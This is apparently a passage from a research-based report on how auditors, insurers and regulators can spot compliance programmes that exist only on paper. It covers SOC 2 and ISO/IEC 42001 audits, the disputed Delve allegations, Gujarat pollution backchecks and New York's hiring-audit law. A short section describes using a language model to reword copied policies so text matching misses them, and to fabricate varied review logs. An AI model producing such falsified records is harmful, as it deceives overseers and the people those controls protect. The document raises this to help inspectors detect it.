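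If the auditor still has too little evidence to judge the control, they should say so and not report that it failed. Similarly, when something restricts an auditor's work on a company's controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Software firms often answer customers' questions about security with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which follows criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The firm's management describes its system and asserts that its controls are suitable, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on both. In some engagements, the accountant also tests whether the controls operated and describes the tests and results, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

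Those fuller reports are called Type II. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, explains that a Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date and does not assess whether they operated effectively. If the chatbot firm has a filter, an alert and a rota on 1 March, it can get a clean Type I report for that date, and the report will still be accurate if staff stop following the rota the next day.

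A Type II report covers a period, and the accountant draws random samples from the whole of it, according to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*. The period is usually six to 12 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022), but it can be shorter. QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) covers the three months from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. A period this short is not improper, but testing over a longer one gives more evidence. If a report on the chatbot firm covered the same winter months, a customer could not learn from it what happened during the reviewer's summer holiday.

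American auditors give their opinion on a listed company's controls as of the end of its fiscal year. If management replaces a bad control early enough for the auditor to test the new one over a sufficient period, the auditor does not have to test the old one for that opinion. This suits investors who want to know whether they can trust the company's controls now. It would suit a safety regulator less well, because a control introduced later in the year would not have protected people who wrote to the chatbot in spring.

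A SOC 2 report's subject matter limits its use for AI safety more than its dates do. These reports cover one or more of five topics: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data correctly), confidentiality and privacy. QuesTek's report covers only security. None of the five topics covers harm to a chatbot's users. The chatbot firm could pass a demanding 12-month Type II examination of its passwords, backups and access rights even if it had nobody to read the self-harm alerts.

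A customer who cares about the promise should therefore look for it among the controls the firm's management describes, then read the accountant's test of it. If the promise isn't there, the report is not evidence of whether the firm keeps it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have to test

ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the subject because it covers how an organisation manages its AI systems and their risks. ISO (2025) published a separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many clauses from both sets of rules in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

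The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier obtains documents on the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and decides whether the organisation is ready to continue. In stage 2, the certifier evaluates whether the organisation has put the system into effect, and must confirm that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), which summarises the general rules, also includes operational control of the client's processes and the monitoring of performance against targets. As written, the rules require the certifier to test whether the system operates, so a firm with a paper-only policy should fail.

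Some of the clauses fit the chatbot firm surprisingly well. If a client works in shifts, the certifier must consider what happens during them when planning the audit, which should lead it to ask who reads alerts at night. The audit team must be competent to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system. This resembles RAND's advice to California's inspectors to start from the hazard. In later years the certifier must review records of complaints it has received, and may look at the firm's website and promotional material, where the one-hour promise is likely to appear.

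How thoroughly the auditors check is less certain. They must conduct interviews, observe, and review documents and records. They may use other methods, such as reperforming a control, but they aren't required to. Tamura (2025), who works for the audit firm Schellman, writes in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* that in practice stage 2 consists of reviewing documents and meeting the people responsible for the system and its controls. Tamura doesn't mention observation, although it may happen during the meetings.

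The certifier agrees the audit dates with the client in advance, and a guide normally accompanies each auditor. A firm could staff its rota properly just for the week of the audit. Inventing six months of records would be harder, which is one reason to check past records as well as current practice. Certifiers can visit at short notice to investigate complaints or follow up changes, but they must tell clients beforehand under what conditions they would do so.

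Auditors also have limited time. The number of audit days depends on how many people work on AI and on the firm's role, according to the accounting firm Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*. If all 12 people at the chatbot firm counted, the estimate would be four days for an AI developer, provider or user, six for a firm responsible for the full life cycle of an AI product, and eight for a firm with several roles. The auditors have to cover the whole management system in that time, so the self-harm review might get an hour or two. That is enough time to do a walkthrough and compare 40 pairs of timestamps, but probably not to read all 40 conversations.

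A certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the initial audit and often relies on sampling, according to Tamura. If a rota broke down a month after certification, the certifier might not have a chance to notice for most of a year.

The certifier also has to ensure that the audit covers all significant processes and risks of the AI system. For a chatbot that distressed people write to, these risks should include self-harm, but the audit may miss it if the firm's own risk assessment leaves it out and the auditors don't notice. The certificate applies only to the management system, and it must state that it does not authorise the firm to label its products or services as certified. The audit is also not a check of legal compliance.

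A firm may have good reasons for not wanting outsiders to read its customers' most private messages. Under the rules, it must tell the certifier before the audit which relevant information it cannot make available. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the two agree on access. A table of times, with names and messages removed, would be enough to check whether the reviewer responded within the promised hour. But somebody independent has to read what the customers wrote to judge whether the reviewer responded sensibly.

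## Which signs in the documents point to a paper-only programme?

A customer, insurer or attorney general checking on a small firm will probably receive a folder of documents, such as a safety policy, a completed questionnaire and perhaps an auditor's report. Few will ever read the firm's logs or question its staff. Some folders contain signs that nobody did the work they describe, and a 2026 dispute over security reports is an unusually detailed example. Most of these signs are weak evidence if the overseer has only one firm's documents, and copied text is one of the weakest, although people tend to notice it first.

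### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help firms pass security audits such as SOC 2. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused it of faking much of the process (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver wrote as an employee of a dissatisfied customer and had compared notes with people at other customers. The main evidence was a spreadsheet, public for a time, that linked to hundreds of draft audit reports.

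The leaked files included 494 draft SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a clumsy sentence about security software "with the feature of scanning the device automatically" and found it in 493. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492.

Of the 494 drafts, 259 were for Type II reports, the kind that covers a period. All 259 gave the same reasons why the auditor could not test four of the controls:

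| Control | Reason given in all 259 drafts |
|---|---|
| Responding to security incidents | There were no incidents |
| Telling staff about changes in key personnel | There were no significant changes |
| Holding cybersecurity insurance | There were no cyber incidents |
| Deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves | No customer had left |

The third reason doesn't fit the control it is given for, since a firm can have insurance without ever making a claim. The explanation about security incidents was also missing a verb in every draft ("because there no security incidents").

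DeepDelver also alleged that the drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its own systems. Other allegations were that the platform supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that a small group of audit firms signed whatever they received.

Delve denies this. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). It said independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certifications. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the company also describes the supposedly pre-filled evidence as templates and says customers can choose their own auditors.

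DeepDelver reproduces an email in which the company told customers that human error had exposed an internal document with links to draft audit reports. If the email is genuine, the two sides agree that the drafts exist and mainly dispute what they show.

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, has since "parted ways" with it, according to TechCrunch's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Insight Partners, which led a $32 million investment in Delve, deleted posts about the deal and then restored the main one. In a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the company alleged that a malicious actor had bought access to its platform to take data. It offered customers free repeat audits and halted all automation that touched audit work. An innocent company whose customers were leaving might take the same steps as a guilty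 one.

Two Delve customers also had security incidents. One traced its breach to a compromised security-scanning tool in its software release process, according to TechInformed. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* covers the other. Neither incident shows that an audit was false, because firms with honest audits suffer breaches too.

None of these accounts mentions a court ruling or a regulator's finding, so the central allegation remains unproven. The counts come from one accuser, and IANS repeats them without saying it checked the files. The accountant Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, found the claims specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

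### Templates and records

A shared template is a good explanation for similar policies. Firms with similar risks need similar rules, and a 12-person firm that writes its own from scratch will probably write them badly. The US Sentencing Guidelines let a small organisation model its programme on another's. However, HHS's health-privacy auditors gave their second-lowest rating to policies copied from a template with no sign of further effort.

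Hundreds of firms can adopt the same rule about deleting a departing customer's data, but they are unlikely to have had the same experience with their customers, so their records of what happened should differ.

Some of the items that DeepDelver complains about, such as standard policies, are ordinary templates. A standard list of ten risks is more doubtful, because a risk assessment should be about the firm that makes it. Board minutes and test results are records. If the platform supplied these records already filled in, "template" is a poor description of them. If it supplied examples for customers to replace, the word is fairer, and customers who clicked "accept" share the blame. DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it didn't have time to rewrite them. Whatever the platform did, that company's programme was paper-only partly because it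 lacked resources.

Shared text is also more revealing where the firms ought to differ. According to DeepDelver, the drafts described a customer's network in the same words whichever cloud company hosted it, changing only the host's name. Two chatbot firms could reasonably both promise to review self-harm conversations within an hour, but if they use different model providers, their accounts of how the filter marks a message should differ. If those accounts are identical, an inspector should ask each firm to show the filter working.

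### How unlikely are 259 identical answers?

Suppose that 259 independent firms each had a 99% chance of losing no customer during the period. The chance that none of them lost one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 259 times:

0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.07

The result would occur about 7% of the time, which is unusual but not absurd. If each firm had a 90% chance of keeping every customer, the probability of 259 identical answers would be 0.90²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. For that probability to reach 50%, each firm's chance would have to be 99.7%.

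The calculation has two weaknesses. Some of the leaked files are test entries or repeat drafts, so there were fewer than 259 firms. With 200 firms, the probability is about 13% under the 99% assumption and still less than one in a billion under the 90% assumption. The firms also weren't fully independent or typical. Many were probably young, and a start-up with three customers can easily go three months without losing one. A start-up is less likely to go three months without a significant change in its key staff, but all 259 drafts reported no such change.

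In a draft, "no customer had left" could be placeholder text that the auditor would replace after asking, rather than a finding. DeepDelver anticipated this defence and compared some drafts with the final reports that customers had published. DeepDelver says the only difference was the auditor's digital signature. This is the article's most important evidence because it bears on what auditors signed, but the article demonstrates it for only a few customers.

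The arithmetic makes it very hard to believe that auditors asked each firm separately and happened to get the same answers. It doesn't show who wrote the answers or whether the firms had good security. In the one draft without the clumsy sentence, the customer had replaced the standard security description with its own, which DeepDelver thought mostly accurate and far more detailed. The tests and conclusions were still the same as in the other drafts, so that customer may well have had strong controls that nobody tested.

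An overseer who discovers that an audit was copied should ignore the audit and return to their earlier view of the firm. They should not conclude that the firm's own programme exists only on paper.

### Comparing several reports

A customer with one report can't see these signs, because every sentence in it may look reasonable. They appear when someone compares several reports.

The AICPA now recommends doing so. Its members' audit practices undergo *peer review*, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer alert in May warned that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the audits seem implausibly quick, or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select about five from different partners at the firm and compare them with each other and with earlier years.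 They look for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests. The article doesn't mention Delve, and the concern is older than the allegations. In February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) quoted an auditor who said that any five reports from some high-volume providers would be the same except for the client's logo. (That auditor works for a competitor of those providers.)

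Five reports are enough to catch an auditor that copies everything. A reviewer will find a match if at least two of the five contain copied results. If the auditor copied results in half of its reports, a random five would include a match about 81% of the time. If it copied them in one report in five, the chance would be only about 26%. An auditor that does careful work for large clients and copies results in reports for small ones could easily pass.

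Many software firms publish a "trust page" that lists their security measures, and these public pages are easier to compare. Oliver reports that DeepDelver claims to have examined 322 such pages hosted by Delve and found the same SOC 2 controls on 321. This is weaker evidence than the identical test results, since firms that follow one standard will list similar controls. It is more serious if the measures don't exist. DeepDelver says that their company could publish a full list before doing any compliance work, and that more than half of the measures on it were never in place.

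A regulator, insurer or model provider may hold documents from hundreds of small AI deployers, so it could compare the firms in the same way. It should start with the response times, late reviews and test results that the firms report, then compare their policies.

### Signs within a single firm's file

One sign that an inspector can find without a second firm's documents is a conclusion written before the evidence for it. DeepDelver found drafts that already contained the auditor's verdict and test results, although the customer's description, diagram and signature were still missing. Auditors can reasonably prepare test procedures in advance, since they often test the same controls, but they can't know the results. At the chatbot firm, an inspector could look for a quarterly report on self-harm reviews with a creation date before the end of the quarter. That date may be misleading, because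 a firm may reuse last quarter's file and keep its original creation date, but the file's version history would show when somebody entered the results.

Policies may also name tools that the firm does not have. According to DeepDelver, one standard policy described a central system for managing all the company's laptops, but in practice each employee uploaded a screenshot of their security settings. This is one of the easiest signs to check, because software leaves invoices, user accounts and settings. If the chatbot firm's policy mentions an "escalation dashboard", the inspector can ask somebody to open it. If nobody can, the firm may have replaced it with something just as good and forgotten to update the policy, so the inspector should then ask what staff use now.

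A firm's documents can also agree with each other simply because one was copied from another. When large customers sent security questionnaires, DeepDelver's company used the platform's AI to answer them. The AI answered about 70% of the questions and took many of the answers from the policies, including claims about the missing laptop system and a security test that nobody had carried out. A buyer who compared the questionnaire with the policy would therefore have found them consistent. Some buyers learned more by asking for the security test report itself, which the company couldn't produce.

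Perfect results are harder to interpret. People are late, get ill and lose passwords, so a long record with no exceptions suggests that somebody is leaving them out. How long it must be depends on how often the control runs. Suppose the chatbot firm's reviewer meets the one-hour deadline 99% of the time. The chance of a perfect record is:

- over 40 flagged conversations, 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%
- over 400 flagged conversations, 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

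A perfect record over six months is therefore no reason to suspect a firm with 40 flags, while at a firm with ten times as many, an inspector should ask about it. Small deployers will mostly be like the first firm, so this sign will rarely help with them. (Pollution readings that bunch just below a legal limit are a related sign, but they too need a lot of data.)

"No exceptions" can also mean that there was nothing to test. DeepDelver quotes a result in which "No exceptions noted" comes before an explanation that the auditor couldn't test the control, so someone skimming the page might count it as a pass. The same wording about the self-harm review would mean only that the filter flagged nobody, because either no customer was in danger or the filter was broken.

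### Price and speed

Testing takes people's time, so a price can be too low, or a deadline too short, for the work it is supposed to cover. DeepDelver says that Delve first offered their company SOC 2 help for $15,000, then $13,000, and finally $6,000 when the company threatened to go to a competitor. The final offer also included help getting the ISO 27001 security certificate and a 200-hour *penetration test*, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the company received only an automated scan.

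The usual price of certification is uncertain. Insight Partners' *Scaling AI-native compliance* describes start-ups that spent several months and tens of thousands of dollars on it. But Insight was explaining why it had invested in a cheaper alternative, and its figure seems to include consultants as well as the audit.

A low price can also have innocent causes. Software can collect evidence that staff used to gather by hand, and even auditors who criticise the fast providers told the Journal of Accountancy that such tools help. The vendors argue that they make SOC 2 more accessible. A start-up with investors' money may also sell at a loss to win customers. Overseers should therefore separate the price of preparing for an audit, which automation can greatly reduce, from the price of testing. A $50 price would be suspicious for an independent test of six months of self-harm reviews, but not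 for a safety policy, which costs almost nothing to copy.

An overseer who can't find out an audit's price can usefully check the auditor's workload instead. IANS suggests asking how many clients an auditor examines each year. Suppose an audit firm has three examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year, and the firm signs 600 reports in that time. That leaves nine hours per report, including the writing. Nine hours might be enough to examine one simple control at a firm of 12 people, but not a firm's whole security programme.

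Speed is sometimes a clearer sign than price. A quick Type I report may be sound, but testing how a policy works in practice requires a period of operation, which software can't shorten. If the chatbot firm set up its review on 1 March, nobody can honestly report in April on how it worked over six months. But if the firm had run the review and kept logs since the previous summer, the same audit could be quick.

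The audit contract may reveal more than the audit report. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) sets out the AICPA's ethical concerns about arrangements between auditors and software vendors. A vendor may compromise an auditor's independence by selling a package that includes the audit and setting the audit fee, or by fixing a deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs. The AICPA's code may also forbid promises such as a "100% pass rate". DeepDelver claims that Delve told their company it had never failed an audit. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) advises firms to be wary of "guaranteed" or extremely fast compliance and to choose the auditor before the software. Plante Moran sells audits, but the advice is sensible because an audit isn't a real test if the client is certain to pass.

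### How much should a template count?

A sign is useful only if it is more common in paper-only programmes than in working ones. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose that an inspector is responsible for 1,000 firms, 400 of which have paper-only programmes. Templates appear in 90% of the paper-only programmes, but also in 60% of the working ones, because busy people use them. The inspector would therefore find a template at 360 of the 400 paper-only firms and at 360 of the 600 others. Finding one raises the probability that a firm's programme is paper-only from 40% to only 50%.

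Now suppose that 80% of the paper-only firms have no operating records, such as a log of reviews, compared with 10% of the others. That gives 320 paper-only firms and 60 working ones, so the probability rises to 320/380, or 84%. The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

probability of paper-only, given the sign = *bp* / (*bp* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

Here *b* is the share of all programmes that are paper-only, *p* is the share of paper-only programmes with the sign, and *w* is the share of working programmes with it. The table applies the formula to several findings, again with invented inputs.

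| What the inspector finds | Paper-only programmes with this sign | Working programmes with this sign | Probability that the programme is paper-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 40% |
| A template | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| No template | 10% | 40% | 14% |
| No operating records | 80% | 10% | 84% |
| No operating records, where working firms often keep none | 80% | 50% | 52% |

On these numbers, finding no template is more informative than finding one. A firm that wrote its own policy has at least thought about it, and the probability that its programme is paper-only falls to 14%.

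The last row matters most for small deployers. The 84% assumes that only 10% of working programmes lack records. That may be reasonable for a bank, but not for firms as informal as the one whose founder reads every alert on a phone. If half of working programmes have no records, missing records are hardly more informative than a template. An inspector of small firms should look for other traces of the work before accusing anyone.

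A second sign can strengthen the evidence, but less than people expect. With the original inputs, the probability of a paper-only programme is 84% when records are missing and 89% when the policy is also a template. This gain assumes that the two signs are unrelated among firms of the same kind. They may well be related, since a founder with no time to adapt a policy probably has no time to keep a log either.

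### When a language model can reword the template

DeepDelver found the shared sentences by searching for exact text, which works only if nobody changes the wording. According to the article, somebody added the word "The" to one standard sentence in August 2025, and a search for the full new sentence would have missed every earlier draft.

More tolerant software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and counts how many runs two documents share. The chatbot firm's promise, "A trained person reviews every conversation flagged for self-harm within one hour," has 12 words and therefore ten runs of three. If a second firm changes "every" to "each", three of the runs change and seven remain. The two sentences then share 7 of the 13 different runs between them, or 54%, which is enough for the software to match them.

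A third firm might write, "Within 60 minutes, somebody with training reads each chat marked for self-harm." The promise is the same, but the two sentences share no three-word sequence, so the software would score them as unrelated. A language model can reword a whole policy this way in seconds and produce a different version for every customer.

Once rewording is this easy, text matching will mostly catch people who have nothing to hide, such as an owner who downloads a template and follows it. Suppose that rewording cuts the share of paper-only programmes with a recognisable template from 90% to 30%, while the share among working programmes stays at 60%. Finding a template would then lower the probability that a programme is paper-only from 40% to 25%. These numbers are invented too, and the real effect could be smaller because honest firms also use language models. But a regulator who kept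 penalising recognisable templates could end up penalising firms whose programmes work.

Software could compare the claims in reports rather than their wording. A language model could list each report's controls, results, exceptions and dates, and a program could then look for firms with suspiciously similar lists. This method would find the pattern even if 259 auditors' reports each used different wording to say that no customer had left. It would also make mistakes, such as treating "we plan to test the filter" as a completed test. Before relying on it, a regulator should try it on firms that inspectors have already visited, and count the paper-only programmes it missed and the working ones it wrongly flagged.

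Even accurate software of this kind works only against people who repeat the same story. Someone faking review logs could ask a language model to give each firm's log its own wording, times and results, along with two late reviews and a plausible excuse for each. To catch that, an inspector needs a record that the firm did not write, such as the model provider's count of flagged messages.

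## Why do independent audits and official reviews miss paper-only programmes?

Outside auditors are the usual source of evidence that a firm did not write itself. In most markets, though, the firm chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. In an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, researchers measured how badly this arrangement distorted pollution audits and how much changing it improved them.

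Honest auditors are not enough, however. New York City has required independent audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023, yet researchers who searched the websites of hundreds of employers found very few published audits. Many of them had serious gaps, but the city agency in charge noticed almost nothing wrong with them.

### Gujarat's pollution audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times, for about a day each, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

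The rules looked strict. Auditors worked in teams of four with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and each team needed a new certificate every two years. A team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all said the audit results were unreliable. Plants under the usual system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings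 they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The researchers used *backchecks*, independent repeats of an auditor's measurements, to find out how false the reports were. Engineers from technical colleges arrived unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.

At plants under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for particulates, a type of air pollution, were within the legal limit, but only 41% were in the backchecks. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

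Someone inventing a reading would sensibly choose one just below the limit, which passes without looking too good. The true readings did not cluster there, as they would have if the cluster in the reported readings had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the state setting the limit at a level plants could barely meet.

The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so a false audit didn't necessarily mean the plant was dirty. Some auditors had apparently written down a barely passing number for quite clean plants because that was cheaper than measuring.

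### A different way to hire the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The regulator classed them as small or medium-sized, with capital investment below about $2 million. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
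- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers backchecked a random 20% of readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, the pool paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

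False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement can't simply be due to more honest auditors signing up. What they reported depended on who had hired them and who might check their work.

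Pollution was also lower under the new system. When the researchers measured it at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, the difference was 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 against a limit of 30, so a plant could improve a good deal and still be far above the limit.

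This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that chance could account for. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small breach, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they could lead to a heavy penalty.

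The average reduction also depends partly on several very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had bad records and their other samples were also dirty, but the smaller figures are a reason to treat the average with caution.

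### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone and doubted that some parts would work without the others.

If the pool had paid auditors more but nobody had checked their readings, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. With backchecks but no random assignment, plants would still have preferred lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable. With random assignment at the old price, auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements.

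Two findings give some indication of what the separate parts of the new system did. Reported pollution under that system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, although the researchers did not randomise that change. Auditors who had recently been backchecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, probably because they realised they could be checked there too. Duflo and colleagues treat this second finding as tentative.

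A regulator copying the scheme for AI deployers would be unwise to adopt only the cheapest part, and would face some problems that regulators in Gujarat did not.

Two engineers measuring pollution with the same equipment should get similar readings, because pollution is a physical quantity. At the 12-person chatbot firm, a second auditor could likewise repeat the comparison of alert times and review times almost exactly. But two careful auditors might disagree about whether the reviewer made the right decision about a distressed customer, because that is a matter of judgement. Paying auditors for accuracy on such questions would mean paying them to agree with the person who does the backcheck.

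The Gujarat regulator could also punish the plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities to about 10% of them at least once. If nobody punishes a deployer for an unfavourable audit, there is less reason to expect the deployer to change, even if the audit is truthful.

The study lasted only two years, and research funds paid for the central pool. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and backcheckers might start to collude over a longer period. They estimate a total cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits from cleaner air and water of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

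The package also made no clear difference to how many plants submitted audits. About 30% submitted none in a given year, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them. There are signs that the plants that submitted no audit under the old system were especially dirty.

### What New York's hiring law requires

The same problem is much larger in New York. Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help choose job candidates or decide on promotions. Most employers lease these tools from a vendor, so they count as deployers here.

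The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* states that an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates or employees about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent and that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

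The main number in these audits is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and this tool's ratio is exactly 0.8.

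Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, but anyone suing it under other discrimination laws could use that figure. An employer that publishes nothing avoids that danger but risks a city fine if someone can show that it owed an audit.

### When a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

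It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, but the law applies only when a tool has enough influence over the decision. According to the city's rules, the employer must do one of the following:

- rely on the tool's output alone;
- give the output more weight than any other factor;
- use the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer that ranks candidates mainly by a tool's score therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and gives the score and the interview equal weight does not. Each employer decides which description fits and does not have to publish its reasoning. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

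Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and many may have been right. One employer said that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. A count of published audits does not capture this avoidance.

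There is also some evidence that employers hid bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. One employer took down a report that included ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. These auditors had no need to lie for their clients, because the clients could choose not to publish an unfavourable report.

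### What the published audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of every audit its researchers could find up to early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though not all such software falls under the law.

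At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The earlier study found only nine low ratios in 386, but much of the difference probably comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The earlier study's reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, a report with 30 of them would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one low ratio.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation excluded those people. In several audits, the excluded applicants far outnumbered those included.

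Suppose that another 20 people applied in the example above and did not state their sex. The published impact ratio for women would still be 0.8, whether the tool advanced or rejected them. If all 20 were women, the actual ratio would be 0.67 if the tool rejected every one, since it would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and 1.0 if it advanced every one.

Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing. Under the most extreme assumption, that all the missing applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is unrealistic. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%. The published ratios are therefore much less certain than they look, but the missing data do not show that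 the tools discriminate.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful result, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on anyone's race or sex, so such an audit would be unlikely to find much bias whatever the tool did in practice. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

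Three-quarters of the reports used real data, but an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then publish an audit with little or no information about its own hiring. In several cases, different employers published partly identical results. Pooling could explain this, so the matching numbers don't prove that an audit was fake, but a job seeker can't learn from them how a particular employer uses the tool.

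These studies provide little direct evidence about small employers. The Cornell sample came mostly from employers that had hired the university's graduates, and the published reports that Gerchick and colleagues discuss include ones from JetBlue and Pfizer. The rules on data would probably work even less well for a small firm. If a company of 12 people hires two staff a year, its selection rates are almost meaningless, so its auditor would have to use pooled or invented data. The firm could then comply fully with the law without revealing anything about its own practice.

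### The agency's own review

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. Its writers, Timko and Schmidt, write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement. Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations, so they do not establish how many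 of the 32 companies broke the law.

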